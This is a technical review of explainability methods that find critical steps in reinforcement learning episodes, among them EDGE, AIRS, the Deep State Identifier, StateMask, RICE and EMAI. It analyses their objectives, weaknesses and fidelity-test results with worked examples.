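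The EDGE paper supports the survey. In it, Guo and colleagues call the constant weights a global explanation. According to the supplement to *EDGE*, they trained one model per game on between 21,500 and 31,900 episodes and then tested it on at least 1,880 others. Producing an explanation took at most three milliseconds. Training took 100 passes through the data, and each pass took over seven minutes for Pong. The claim in the StateMask paper is therefore wrong, even though three of EDGE's four authors also worked on StateMask. However, a new target agent does require a new model, because the model learns from that agent's episodes.

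The supplement also describes a local version of EDGE, which explains individual episodes and still needs only one model. It replaces the constant weights with weights that a small added network computes separately for each episode. In Kick-And-Defend, a game between a simulated kicker and a goalkeeper, this version predicted 98.9% of results correctly, compared with 99.7% for the standard version. Its explanations were also less stable when the researchers added noise to the input.

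### AIRS: weights that change with the episode

In AIRS, episode-specific weights are the standard. Yu and colleagues designed it for security tasks such as disguising malware, where an analyst may want to know why one particular attempt failed. The model predicts the return as

r = Σ θ(xᵢ)·g(xᵢ) + b

A recurrent network turns each state into a vector xᵢ that also reflects the states before it. A second network computes the number g(xᵢ) from each vector, and a third computes the weight θ(xᵢ). All three networks are trained together to reduce the squared error of the predicted return. Because the weight is a function of xᵢ, the model can compute weights for a new episode without further training. In the experiments, training took 2 to 13 minutes, and scoring 500 episodes took less than half a minute.

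Weights that can change freely are hard to interpret. If xᵢ changes slightly, the prediction can change because g changes or because the weight itself changes:

∇r = θ·∇g + g·∇θ

The weight describes how the prediction depends on a step only if the last term is small. AIRS therefore penalizes any difference between ∇r and θ·∇g, which equals that term. The penalty also encourages similar explanations for similar episodes.

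After training, AIRS discards the time steps whose states correlate least with the return across all episodes. The importance of each remaining step is the absolute value of its weight. Yu and colleagues tested this filter on selfish mining, a way of cheating at cryptocurrency mining. AIRS found influential steps reliably when the filter kept between a third and two thirds of the steps, but did much worse when it kept them all, so a good part of its success depends on a simple correlation.

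AIRS ranks steps by the size of θ alone, so a step's score is best read as a sensitivity, meaning how much the predicted return would change if g changed at that step. This differs from the step's contribution to the prediction, which is the product θ·g. Suppose two steps have weights of 2 and 5, and their values of g are 3 and 0. They contribute 6 and 0 to the predicted return, but the second step gets the higher score. The absolute value also removes the sign, so the score doesn't distinguish a step that raised the predicted return from one that lowered it.

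The recordings do not fully determine the weights. Doubling the weight θ and halving g at one step leaves the prediction unchanged, so the ranking of steps depends partly on the penalty and on chance during training. Yu and colleagues found that, across ten runs with different random seeds, AIRS's scores varied less than those from saliency methods and slightly less than those from an attention layer.

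### Deep State Identifier: removing frames from a video

The Deep State Identifier, introduced in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, finds important steps in videos without a record of the agent's actions. Its detector gives each frame a mask value between 0 and 1. The program multiplies each frame by its mask value, so frames with values near 0 almost disappear, and passes the masked frames to the return predictor. If the prediction is still accurate, the remaining frames contain enough information to predict the return.

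The detector learns by reducing three losses, or penalties, at once:

- The importance preservation loss is the predictor's error on the frames that the detector keeps. It prevents the detector from removing frames the predictor needs, but on its own it allows the detector to keep everything.
- The compactness loss is the sum of the mask values. It prevents the detector from keeping everything, but it can also push out useful frames.
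- The reverse loss is the negative of the predictor's error on the removed frames. It prevents the detector from leaving useful frames out, because the loss is lowest when the removed frames are useless for prediction.

For episodes that end in success or failure, the published code differs slightly from the formula for the reverse loss. It pushes the prediction from the removed frames towards 0.5, a coin toss. This is more sensible, because a prediction that is wrong in every episode is as informative as one that is always right.

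Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, who developed the method, used a grid world to test what each loss contributes. The agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. The researchers labelled the critical states themselves and compared their labels with the states the detector flagged. They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged states that are correct with the share of critical states that the detector finds.

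| Losses used | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Importance preservation only | 69.0 |
| Importance preservation and compactness | unstable |
| Compactness and reverse | 74.4 |
| Importance preservation and reverse | 76.1 |
| All three | 80.3 |

With importance preservation alone, the detector flagged every state and still scored 69.0, so the full method's score of 80.3 is less impressive than it looks.

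Another measurement supports the reverse loss more strongly. Without this loss, the predictor predicted the result correctly 87.7% of the time from the frames the detector kept and 89.3% of the time from those it removed. The detector had found enough frames to predict the result but had left out others that were just as informative. With all three losses, the figures were 89.5% and 64.6%.

The detector also learned to rate the same event as more or less important depending on what came before. Its average confidence was 81% for states just before or after the agent opened a door while carrying the key, but 67% if the agent did not have the key. For ordinary states, it was between 50% and 57%.

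Liu and colleagues also tested the detector on agents whose episodes were not in its training data. In Pong, they disturbed the agent's actions in the 30 states that the detector rated highest and, for comparison, in 30 randomly chosen states. The table shows how much the agent's win rate dropped in each case, in percentage points.

| Agent tested | Random states | Detector trained on one agent | Detector trained on several agents |
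|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 54.9 | 77.7 | 85.9 |
| New random seed | 63.3 | 30.7 | 85.5 |
| Different amount of training | 50.2 | 30.6 | 83.7 |
| Different network architecture | 49.9 | 39.6 | 76.5 |

A detector trained on one agent did worse on new agents than picking states at random. Training on ten agents largely solved this. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method can work for any unseen agent if the recordings cover the states of the environment. This is plausible, but they tested it in only one game, with agents from the same training code.

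### Predicting the outcome and causing it

EDGE, AIRS and the Deep State Identifier all look for steps that help predict the return. A step can be predictive even if no action taken there could change the return.

Suppose the robot is still learning and chooses the correct passage at the junction in only 60% of episodes. In the other 40%, it enters a dead end. After that choice, none of its actions can change whether it reaches the goal. A model receives videos of these episodes and has to predict the return, which is 10 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't.

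| State | Best prediction from this state | Mean squared error | Best minus worst action value | Average loss from one random action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Junction | 6 | 24 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Inside a passage | 10 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The junction looks the same in every episode, so the best prediction from that frame is the average return of 6. One frame later, the robot is inside a passage and the return is certain. A detector that keeps the frames that predict the return would flag the frame inside the passage and could remove the junction. Yet a random action at the junction reduces the expected return from 6 to 3.3, while one inside the passage doesn't change it.

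EDGE also takes the actions as input, which helps, because the robot's action at the junction predicts the return perfectly. But the next state predicts it perfectly too, so the model can fit the recordings equally well using either one. In a recurrent network, the vector for the step inside the passage also carries information about the junction, so a high score at one step may be due to an earlier one.

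The published results contain similar cases. The last few steps of the lost Pong game show that the agent lost, but by then it was out of position, and a different action may have been too late to help. In the grid world, Liu and colleagues counted the states just before and just after a door opens as critical. The detector's F1 score therefore rises when it flags frames that show the agent has already succeeded.

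The grid-world recordings have another weakness. Some came from a search algorithm that solves the task optimally and others from an agent that explored at random. The failures presumably came from the random agent. If so, the predictor could tell success from failure by how purposefully the agent moved, without learning which moments decided the result.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the predictor to identify which of two agents had produced an episode, rather than to predict the return. Both agents reached the goal, but one always entered a wrong room first, and the detector flagged the frames in that room. This is useful for comparing agents, but it also shows that the method finds evidence for whatever label the researchers provide, whether or not the flagged states caused anything.

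A misleading step can also come before the decisive one. If the robot fails in some episodes because it started with a nearly empty battery, a warning light in the first frame predicts the failure, even though choosing a different passage could not have prevented it.

Finding out whether the choice at a flagged step affected the result requires changing the action there and letting the agent continue. Fidelity tests do this for many episodes. Yu and colleagues also describe one failed attack on a simulated computer network, in which AIRS flagged a step near the middle. When they replaced the agent's action at that step with a random one, the agent went on to take over the whole network. This suggests the original action was a mistake, although chance may have played a part in a single run.

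Another approach builds assumptions about causes into the model. In *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) start with a graph of which variables directly affect which others, then use recorded episodes to learn how. For each episode, the program infers the chance events that occurred, changes one variable at an earlier step, recalculates everything that depends on it, and measures how much the agent's current action or its action value changes. In Blackjack, the agent's recent actions influenced its current decision more than earlier ones did, while the importance of its hand and the dealer's card stayed roughly constant over time. In the 2023 journal version, the scores for a lunar lander peaked three times: in free fall, while it slowed its descent, and at touchdown. The method explains the agent's current action but does not identify which steps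 determined the return. It also needs the agent's policy and action values, and a wrong graph can produce wrong explanations. Wang and colleagues expect the method to struggle with images, which contain too many interacting variables.

### Gaps in the recordings and long episodes

Even a predictor with high accuracy may have learned little about the episodes that need explaining. One of Guo and colleagues' comparison networks predicted 88.9% of Pong results correctly, but they found that it was completely biased towards wins and could not recognise losses. Its saliency map would be useless for explaining a lost game. They also found that the methods that best explained the predictor were not always the best at finding steps that mattered to the agent.

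The Pong test with new agents shows that scores can be very unreliable for states missing from the recordings. A neural network still scores an unfamiliar state, but the score doesn't indicate that it may be unreliable. A Gaussian process can estimate the uncertainty of its outputs, but EDGE doesn't provide such an estimate for its importance weights, a limitation Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Training on recordings from a variety of agents helps, as it did in Pong.

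Long episodes make the task harder because each one provides only one return, however many steps it has. EDGE's Pong data had one return for every 200 steps. Cheng, Wu and colleagues attribute EDGE's weak results in StarCraft II and the card game DouDizhu to long episodes. These games are also more complex than Pong in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

Researchers have found ways to handle long episodes, but each has a drawback. In the Atari game Seaquest, episodes lasted over 2,650 steps on average, and Liu and colleagues cut them into pieces of 200 for training. If a decision has its effect 500 steps later, the decision and its effect never appear in the same piece, so the detector cannot learn the connection directly. For driving and malware, where single steps had no obvious effect, Yu and colleagues looked for the most important stretch covering 5%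 of the episode. In an episode of 1,000 steps, this narrows the search to 50 steps but does not show which of them mattered.

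## How does a mask network find the steps that do not matter?

StateMask changes the agent's actions instead of relying on recordings. It trains a mask network to replace the target agent's actions with random ones wherever this leaves the return unchanged. If a random action does no harm at a step, the agent's choice there cannot matter much. The critical steps are those where the network keeps the agent's own action.

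### One choice at each step

At every step, the mask network receives the same state as the target agent and chooses 0 or 1. The agent's action goes ahead if the network chooses 0, but if it chooses 1, a program replaces that action with a different one picked at random. The step's importance score is the probability that the network assigns to keeping the agent's action.

Nobody can label in advance which actions the mask network should keep and which it should replace, because the harm from one random action may appear hundreds of steps later and may depend on which later actions are also replaced. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat masking as a separate reinforcement learning problem. They freeze the target agent and treat it as part of the environment, so only the mask network learns. At each step, the network either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a random one. In turn-based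 games such as Connect 4, the opponents' moves are also part of the environment. Because such a game can end on an opponent's move, the program counts the final result as the target agent's final reward.

In a StarCraft II game that the agent won, the mask network gave high scores to the opening steps, in which the agent produced workers and put up the buildings it needed for an army. It gave low scores to the last steps. By then the opponent's army was gone, and the agent's units would have destroyed the remaining buildings automatically, whatever the agent did.

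For the robot, one replacement costs nothing in the corridor. At the junction both alternatives are dead ends, so a replacement costs 10. Beside the ledge one alternative is safe and the other is a fall, so it costs 5 on average. These costs are 1.5 times the best-minus-average scores of 6.7 and 3.3, because best minus average includes the agent's own action among the random ones. For a greedy agent with n actions and exact action values, the relation is

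cost of one replacement = n/(n − 1) × (best − average)

The two measures rank single replacements identically if every state has the same number of actions. They can differ when that number varies, as it does with legal moves in a card game.

### Forcing the network to mask something

Let η(target) be the expected return of the target agent on its own and η(masked) its expected return when the mask network intervenes. The objective is to minimise

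|η(masked) − η(target)|

A mask network that never replaces an action gets a perfect score of zero without explaining anything. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues require the average share of replaced actions to be at least c.

The choice of c affects what the scores mean. Suppose the robot's route has ten steps, with eight in the corridor followed by the junction and the ledge. With c = 0.8, the best mask replaces all eight corridor actions and keeps the other two. The return stays at 10, and the junction and the ledge both get a score of 1, although a mistake at the junction lowers the return by twice as much on average as one at the ledge. With c = 0.85, the mask must also replace some critical actions. It loses the least return by replacing the action at the ledge half the time, which lowers the return to 7.5 and the ledge's score to 0.5. A perfectly trained mask therefore ranks critical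 steps against each other only when the constraint forces it to replace some of them.

The training code implements the requirement as a bonus equal to a weight w times the average probability of replacement. Cheng and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 0.01 and chose 0 for five of their ten games, so nothing rewarded masking in those games. The scores can still be informative, probably because training pushes the network towards keeping the agent's action where replacing it does harm, and pushes harder the greater the harm. If a replacement is harmless, neither choice has an advantage, so nothing moves the probability far from its starting value. If this is right, the finer differences between scores depend partly on when training stopped.

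### Why the obvious update oscillates

Cheng and colleagues point out that training may never close the gap between the two returns if each round only trains the network to raise the masked return when it is too low, or to lower it when it is too high. Suppose the target agent's return is 6 and the masked return is 5.9. An update meant only to raise the masked return may overshoot to 6.4, and the next, meant only to lower it, may bring it down to 5.5. Both updates move the return in the intended direction, but the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5.

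What they need is an update that raises the return, but not too far. If the old masked return is below the target, the gap cannot grow as long as the new return satisfies

η(old) ≤ η(new) ≤ 2η(target) − η(old)

The upper limit is as far above the target as the old return is below it. With a target of 6 and an old return of 5, the new return must be between 5 and 7.

The difficulty is that nobody knows η(new) before trying the new mask. Cheng and colleagues borrow a solution from Trust Region Policy Optimization, an earlier algorithm for training agents in cautious steps. It predicts the new return from data collected with the old mask:

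L = η(old) + Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π_new(a|s) A_old(s,a)

Here a is the network's choice to keep or replace, and A_old is the advantage of that choice under the old mask. The weight ρ(s) reflects how often the agent visits state s under the old mask. The surrogate L is slightly wrong because it uses these old visit frequencies, and a new mask changes which states the agent visits. The error is at most C·D, where C is a constant and D is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new masks in any state. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

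Combining the two results gives the paper's theorem. The gap does not grow if

L ≥ η(old) + C·D

L + C·D ≤ 2η(target) − η(old)

The training procedure turns this into a constrained problem, which is to make L as large as possible while keeping it below the mirror-image limit and keeping the new mask close to the old one. A Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that acts as an adjustable price for breaking a constraint, enforces the limit. The procedure runs as follows:

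1. The program plays 500 episodes with the target agent alone to estimate η(target), and sets λ to 0.
2. It plays with the current mask and records the states, the mask's choices and the rewards.
3. It estimates the advantage of each choice, using a value network that it trains for the mask.
4. It updates the mask network with PPO. If λ is below 1, the update raises the return, and if λ is above 1, the update lowers it. In both cases the masking bonus is added.
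5. It lowers λ if the predicted return is under the limit and raises λ if it is over, then returns to step 2.

Suppose the target is 6 and the masked return has overshot to 7. The limit is now 2 × 6 − 7 = 5, well below the predicted return, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, the network starts to lower the return. The direction of training still flips, as in the simple version, but only after a large or lasting violation. PPO also discourages the network from changing the probability of a choice by more than about 20% in one update, which keeps each overshoot small.

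### What the theorem guarantees

An update that meets both conditions cannot widen the gap between the masked return and the target. Leaving the mask unchanged can also meet both conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the gap shrinks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training converges at least to a local optimum. A gap that never grows must settle at some value, but the theorem doesn't show that this value is small.

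The guarantee also applies only when the masked return is not already above the target. Adding the two conditions gives η(old) + C·D ≤ η(target), which is impossible if the masked return is higher. This rarely matters for a skilled agent, because random actions almost always lower its return. They can raise a poor agent's return, and training then relies on λ to bring it back down, without the theorem's guarantee.

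The program does not enforce the conditions exactly. The constant C would make the policy updates tiny, so Cheng and colleagues limit the average divergence instead of the largest, and then replace that limit with PPO's clipping. The program also estimates all the returns from a finite number of episodes. The evidence that real training behaves as the theory describes is therefore empirical. In all ten games, the gap, averaged over three runs, fell steadily until it levelled off.

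Finally, the theorem is only about the return, not whether the mask identifies the right steps. Two masks with the same return are equally good by this standard, even if they keep entirely different actions.

### How well the return survived

After training, Cheng and colleagues compared the agent's average return with and without the mask over 500 episodes and repeated the comparison three times. The mean relative error across the ten games was 5.17%, and the largest was 14.98%.

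| Game | Target agent's return | Relative error | Masking weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 99.34 | 0.00% | 0 |
| StarCraft II | 0.11 | 0.40% | 0 |
| Pong | 0.20 | 0.89% | 0.0001 |
| Connect 4 | 0.91 | 2.09% | 0.001 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −0.13 | 2.58% | 0 |
| Pendulum | −144.16 | 5.56% | 0 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.76 | 6.43% | 0.00001 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 0.13 | 7.78% | 0 |
| Breakthrough | 0.98 | 11.02% | 0.001 |
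| DouDizhu | 0.40 | 14.98% | 0.001 |

Relative errors are hard to compare between games because they depend on the size of the original return. DouDizhu has the largest relative error, but its return changed by only about 0.06, compared with about 0.11 in Breakthrough. The errors are also absolute values, so they do not show whether the masked agent did better or worse.

A small error is impressive only if the network replaced many actions, since replacing very few will always preserve the return. The 0.00% error in CartPole is therefore difficult to interpret, because the network was not rewarded for masking there. Cheng and colleagues plot the share of replaced actions for Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a larger w could increase that share with little effect on how well the method found critical steps. The two largest errors in the table both occur at the highest w, as expected if a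 stronger incentive to mask reduces the return, but Connect 4 had the same w and an error of only 2.09%.

### Good and bad decisions that cancel out

A mask network can preserve the average return while still masking some important decisions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask may miss helpful and harmful steps in the same trajectory if their effects offset each other.

Suppose the robot passes two pairs of crates, each with a full crate worth 5 and an empty one, and opens one crate in each pair. It always opens the full crate in the first pair and the empty one in the second, so its return is 5. Replacing its action at either pair makes it open the other crate in that pair.

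| Actions replaced | Return | Gap to the original return |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 0 |
| First pair only | 0 | 5 |
| Second pair only | 10 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 0 |

Each choice is worth 5, but replacing both leaves the return unchanged. Since the network gets a bonus for masking, its best solution is to replace both, so both decisions count as unimportant. Changes can also cancel out across episodes, because the objective compares averages. A mask that turns ten wins into losses and ten losses into wins has a gap of zero.

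### RICE: a simpler objective with a blind spot

A year later, a partly overlapping team simplified the training. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, wanted critical states as starting points for retraining an agent, and they assume that in every state a random action is on average no better than what the agent would do:

E[A(s,a)] ≤ 0 for all s, with a drawn at random

Under this assumption masking can never raise the return. The agent's own actions have an average advantage of zero, and each replacement substitutes actions whose average advantage is zero or less. The gap is then simply η(target) − η(masked), and the way to close it is to make the masked return as high as possible. The network no longer needs a mirror-image limit or a multiplier. It learns by ordinary PPO from the reward

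R′ = R + α × (1 if the network replaces the action, otherwise 0)

The bonus α prevents the network from keeping every action. It works much like the penalty η in a lazy-MDP. However, the mask network can only keep or discard the actions the target agent chose, so its scores describe the existing agent. Varying α between 0.0001 and 0.01 made little difference to how well the method found critical steps.

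RICE defends its assumption on the grounds that a trained agent performs much better than an untrained one. That is true of whole episodes, but the assumption concerns every state. It fails at the second pair of crates, where the robot always chooses wrongly and any replacement gains 5. A network that maximises the return would replace the action there and keep the robot's action at the first pair, for a return of 10. The list of critical states would then include the robot's good decision and omit its mistake.

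The StateMask team had already tested this kind of objective and found it less faithful than StateMask for poorly trained agents. In the supplement to their paper, Cheng and colleagues describe an alternative called PPOMask, which also maximises the masked return and rewards masking. The incentive is the same as in RICE, although PPOMask adds the bonus to the training loss rather than to the reward. They compared PPOMask with StateMask on weak agents, using policies from halfway through training in Pong, Connect 4 and Breakthrough, and the least successful of three available kickers in Kick-And-Defend. The table shows the relative error in the return.

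| Weak agent in | StateMask | PPOMask |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2.57% | 3.86% |
| Connect 4 | 3.05% | 5.77% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 5.34% | 7.53% |
| Breakthrough | 12.89% | 28.57% |

PPOMask's masked agents played better than the originals, but PPOMask did worse in fidelity tests. Cheng and colleagues explain that it may win by randomising the moves that lost the game. In one game that the weak Connect 4 agent lost, StateMask flagged the second-to-last move, after which the agent could no longer win. Training a mask network to win would favour randomising that move.

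RICE's results look more favourable. Across eight tasks, including simulated walking robots, driving and network defence, Cheng and colleagues found that its fidelity was similar to StateMask's. Some of these agents could still improve a lot, so the quality of the agents doesn't fully explain the difference. A more likely reason is that RICE's assumption is about how the agent compares with random behaviour, not with the best action. A driver who steers somewhat badly still does better than one who steers at random, so masking doesn't help. But in a board game with few legal moves, a random alternative to a losing move has a fair chance of being better. RICE's objective therefore seems safe where random actions are nearly always terrible, but risky for finding the mistakes of an agent that sometimes does worse than random.

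### Two keys, two masks

More than one mask can be perfect. Suppose the robot must unlock a door before the goal, and it picks up a key at each of two places along its route, though it needs only one. If its action at one of these places is replaced, it walks past that key. The mask network's input includes the robot's position but not whether it already carries a key. A mask can replace the action at either place, but not both, and still leave the robot with a key, so two different masks work equally well.

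| Actions replaced | Return | Places named as critical |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | Both |
| First place only | 10 | Second |
| Second place only | 10 | First |
| Both | 0 | Neither |

Replacing the action at either one of the two places alone preserves the return. The two possible masks mark different states as critical, but they have equal returns and replace equally many actions, so every version of the objective scores them equally. If the network replaces the action with probability p at the first place and q at the second, the expected loss is 10pq. Lowering either probability to zero removes the loss, and there is then no reason to lower the other. Which state the network marks as critical therefore depends on its starting weights and on chance.

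The value gap gives a third result. On the recorded trajectory it is zero at both keys, because the robot would take the second key if it missed the first, and it already has a key when it reaches the second. The results differ because a value gap measures the effect of changing one decision while the agent otherwise behaves as usual, whereas a mask identifies a set of decisions that can all be random at once. The RICE paper describes its network as approximating the action value of the agent's choice minus the average action value in that state, but that difference is zero at both keys, and the mask must still keep the agent's action at one of them.

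A mask network that can see whether the robot has a key has another problem. If the mask always replaces the action at the first place, the robot never reaches the second place with a key during training. In the normal episodes that the user later scores with the mask, the robot always has a key by that point. Mask networks in general learn from disrupted episodes and score undisrupted ones, so some of the states they score may have been rare or absent in training.

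Training several masks from different starting weights would help reveal such cases. Every good mask keeps the robot's action at the junction, but each key would be on the list for some masks and not for others. StateMask's experiments used three random seeds. The published results show how much the fidelity scores varied, but two masks that select different keys could have the same score.

### Masking a team

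Backups like the second key are common in teams, where one member can often do another's job. StateMask explains each agent separately and treats the others as part of the environment. If two robots can each fetch the one key the team needs, each robot's mask will mark that robot's actions as unimportant, because the other robot will fetch the key. Applying both masks together would leave the team without the key.

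In the 2025 conference paper *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues train the masks together. Their method, EMAI, gives each team member a masking agent that observes only what that member observes. During training, a central network combines the masking agents' value estimates into one estimate for the whole team. It uses only non-negative weights, so an increase in one masking agent's estimate never lowers the team's estimate. The masking agents receive a bonus for each team member they mask, and an additional loss penalises any difference between the estimated masked return and the team's original return.

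That loss acts on estimates, and each masking agent still picks the choice with the higher estimated value, so whether the team's actual return stays the same has to be tested. Chen and colleagues instead tested whether EMAI could find the most important agent. At each step, they randomised the actions of the top-ranked agent and measured the change in the team's reward. They divided this by the change from randomising an agent picked by chance, so a score of 1 means EMAI did no better than chance.

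On seven tasks from StarCraft battles, football and navigation, EMAI scored between 1.22 and 4.34, and separately trained StateMask networks scored between 0.74 and 2.86. The separate masks did worst in a battle of 27 units against 30, where one would expect the most substitutes. Their score of 0.74 there was worse than chance, while EMAI scored 1.60. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that StateMask's scores are meant for comparing steps of one agent, and scores from separately trained networks need not be on the same scale. In the two football tasks, EMAI was ahead by only about 11%.

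In the large battle, EMAI picked out units on the flanks that spread out to surround the enemy. A viewer watching only the units that were shooting might have missed them. EMAI identifies which agents matter at a given step, but it was not tested on which steps matter most. Chen and colleagues also note that in more complex settings, an agent's importance may depend on abilities such as perception and planning as well as on its actions.

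*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) trains the agents' policies at the same time as their masks, so it does not explain a fixed target agent. Each agent has a mask network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. The agent follows its policy when the number is above 0.5 and acts at random otherwise. Agents share the states in which they acted at random so that the others can explore elsewhere.

It is also unclear how the masks learn which steps matter. The stated aim is to preserve the return, but the loss given for the mask network only pulls its average output towards 0.5. A network that outputs 0.5 at every step would reduce this loss to zero while making every action random. Maliha and Hougen mention other loss terms for preserving reward and for fidelity, but give no formula for the fidelity term.

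The MAGIC-MASK paper's results also have problems. Disturbing the steps each method flagged reduced reward by 15.0% to 16.2% for MAGIC-MASK and by 10.1% to 14.9% for four other methods. A larger fall is better by the paper's own criterion, yet the text describes MAGIC-MASK's falls as the smallest. Each method also had its own trained agents, so the differences in reward may come from the agents as well as the explanations. The reported average reward for Pong is 22.5, although a standard game ends at 21 points. The paper therefore provides little evidence that sharing masks improves explanations, and EMAI is the better-supported extension to teams.

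### What masking costs

Training a mask network takes far more computation than calculating a value gap when the agent's own network supplies the values. In the RICE experiments, on a server with eight high-end graphics processors, training a StateMask network took from 26 minutes for a simulated running robot to over 30 hours for a driving task. RICE's simpler objective reduced training time by about 17% on average because it doesn't require repeated estimates of the two returns. Much of the training time is spent running the environment. A malware task used only 32,349 samples but took 14 hours, or about 1.6 seconds per sample, compared with 0.05 seconds for a hopping robot.

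Once trained, a StateMask network scores a trajectory about as quickly as a value function does. But if the developers retrain the target agent, the mask network still describes the old version. Tan and colleagues add that an inaccurate mask network harms any work that relies on it, such as improving the agent at the flagged states.

Masking also needs an environment in which the agent can safely fail. An untrained mask network that replaces half of the robot's actions would send it into a dead end in half of its episodes and over the ledge in one in eight. This would be too dangerous with a real robot or car, so in practice the method needs a simulator. StateMask and RICE both argue that developers usually have one because they trained the agent in it. One-step rollouts need a simulator that can return to a chosen state, but masking can play every episode from the start. The scores describe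 only the simulated world, so masking cannot identify a ledge as critical if the simulator leaves it out.

Limiting the random actions to safe ones would reduce the danger, but it would also hide the steps where a wrong action does harm. In their driving task, Maliha and Hougen exclude manoeuvres that would cause a collision. If the robot's random actions excluded the fall in the same way, only the safe action would remain beside the ledge. Replacing the robot's action there would not reduce its reward, so the ledge would get the same score as the corridor.

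## Which methods pick the right steps when they are tested?

Researchers need to know which steps are critical before they can mark a method's list as right or wrong. They know this for the robot, because anyone can work out its action values by hand, but they don't know it for most trained agents.

### Why there is rarely an answer key

People can label the critical states by hand when the environment is small enough. Liu and colleagues did this for their grid world in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, but they call hand-labelling expensive and impractical in general. Such labels also record what a person thinks matters in the task, but the target agent may easily recover from a mistake that the person considers fatal.

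A computer could work out which steps are critical by brute force, returning to every state of an episode, trying every action, letting the agent finish the episode many times and averaging the returns. In the StarCraft II task that Cheng and colleagues used for StateMask, the agent chooses from 165 actions. With 100 attempts per action, labelling one game of 1,000 decisions would require playing 16.5 million partial games. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a simulated humanoid tries to run past a blocker, each action consists of 17 continuous numbers, so no program can try every action.

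Even with a complete table of action values, researchers would still have to choose how to measure how critical a state is. The gap between the best and worst action values is the same at the junction and the ledge, but the gap between the best and average values is larger at the junction.

Game theory sometimes provides a partial check on the steps a method picks. In one game of Connect 4 that the agent won, StateMask flagged the opening move. Cheng and colleagues cite a 1988 analysis by Victor Allis, which found that opening in the centre column typically brings an advantage. This makes StateMask's choice plausible, but it doesn't show how much the opening mattered to this agent against this opponent, who might have lost anyway.

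Researchers therefore usually test an explanation by interfering with the agent. If the flagged steps are critical, replacing the agent's actions at those steps with random ones should change the return a great deal.

### The fidelity test, step by step

Guo and colleagues introduced the standard version of this test with EDGE. They did not want to edit actions in a stored recording, because the later states would no longer follow from the new actions. Their test runs the environment again instead:

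1. The explanation method scores every step of a recorded episode, and a program takes the K highest-scoring steps.
2. Among these, the program finds the longest unbroken run of consecutive steps. Its length is l.
3. The program restarts the episode and replays the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
4. It takes random actions for the next l steps.
5. The target agent takes over again and finishes the episode.
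6. The program records d, the difference between the original return and the new one.

The fidelity score is

log(l/T) − log(|d|/d_max)

where T is the length of the episode and d_max is the largest possible change in return in that game. A low score is good, since it means that a short disturbance had a large effect. In the StateMask and RICE papers, Cheng and colleagues reverse the sign, so that a high score is good.

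Suppose a method flags the top 10% of steps in a 200-step episode, or 20 steps. The longest unbroken run of flagged steps is 10 steps long, which is 5% of the episode. Taking random actions during that run lowers the return from 80 to 40. The largest possible change in this game is 100, so the change is 40% of the maximum change. The score is log 0.05 − log 0.4 = −3.00 + 0.92 = −2.08, or 2.08 with the sign reversed. This is the logarithm of 8, because 40% is eight times 5%.

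Because the test uses the absolute value of d, it also works on lost games. Random actions that turn a loss into a win count as much as those that turn a win into a loss.

The formula is undefined when the return does not change, because it takes the logarithm of that change. This will happen often in games that end in a win or a loss. RICE avoids most such cases by averaging the change in return before taking the logarithm.

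The other weakness is that each method's own scores determine how long its run is. If a second method flags 20 scattered steps in the same episode, its longest run is a single step. If a random action there lowers the return from 80 to 75, the score with the sign reversed is log(0.05/0.005) = 2.30. This is higher than the first method's 2.08, even though random actions in the first method's run lowered the return eight times as much. In a win-or-loss game the change cannot exceed d_max, so the highest possible score is 5.30 for a run of one step and 2.30 for a run of 20. The formula therefore puts methods at a disadvantage if their own scores change smoothly from step to step, because they tend to have long runs.

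RICE uses a better version of the test. It slides a fixed-width window along the episode and disturbs the window with the highest average importance. Every method therefore picks the same number of steps, so the methods differ only in how much they change the return. It is unclear which version produced the StateMask results. The main text by Cheng and colleagues describes a window of chosen length that contains as many critical steps as possible, but their supplement describes the longest run of critical steps.

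### EDGE against other trained models

Guo and colleagues compared EDGE with other ways of explaining a return predictor: saliency methods, an attention layer, Rationale Net (which selects part of the input before making its prediction) and RUDDER (which spreads the final reward over the earlier steps). EDGE had the best fidelity scores in Pong, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend.

They ran a second test, which they call an attack. They used each method to explain 2,000 games that the agent had won and listed the 30 time steps most often flagged as critical. They then ran 500 new games in which the agent acted randomly at those steps. Unlike the fidelity test, the attack disturbs all the flagged steps, including scattered ones, and uses games that the method has not explained.

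The results support EDGE strongly in Pong but only weakly in You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend. In Pong, the attack based on EDGE lowered the agent's win rate by 65.47 percentage points, and the next best attack lowered it by 30.33. The attention layer was a close second in the other two games, at 33.93 points to EDGE's 35.13 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 41.20 to EDGE's 43.47 in Kick-And-Defend. In the supplement, Guo and colleagues report significance tests on their three runs. EDGE's lead in Pong was significant against all four alternatives, but only three of the eight comparisons in the other two games were significant at the usual 5% level.

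### StateMask against EDGE and value-based scores

The StateMask paper has the broadest comparison. Cheng and colleagues explained 500 trajectories of each target agent in ten games, set K to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the steps, and repeated everything with three random seeds. They compared StateMask with EDGE and with two scores based on value functions. Value-max ranks steps by the state value V(s). The other score, which they call LazyMDP, uses the lazy gap, the best action value minus the average one.

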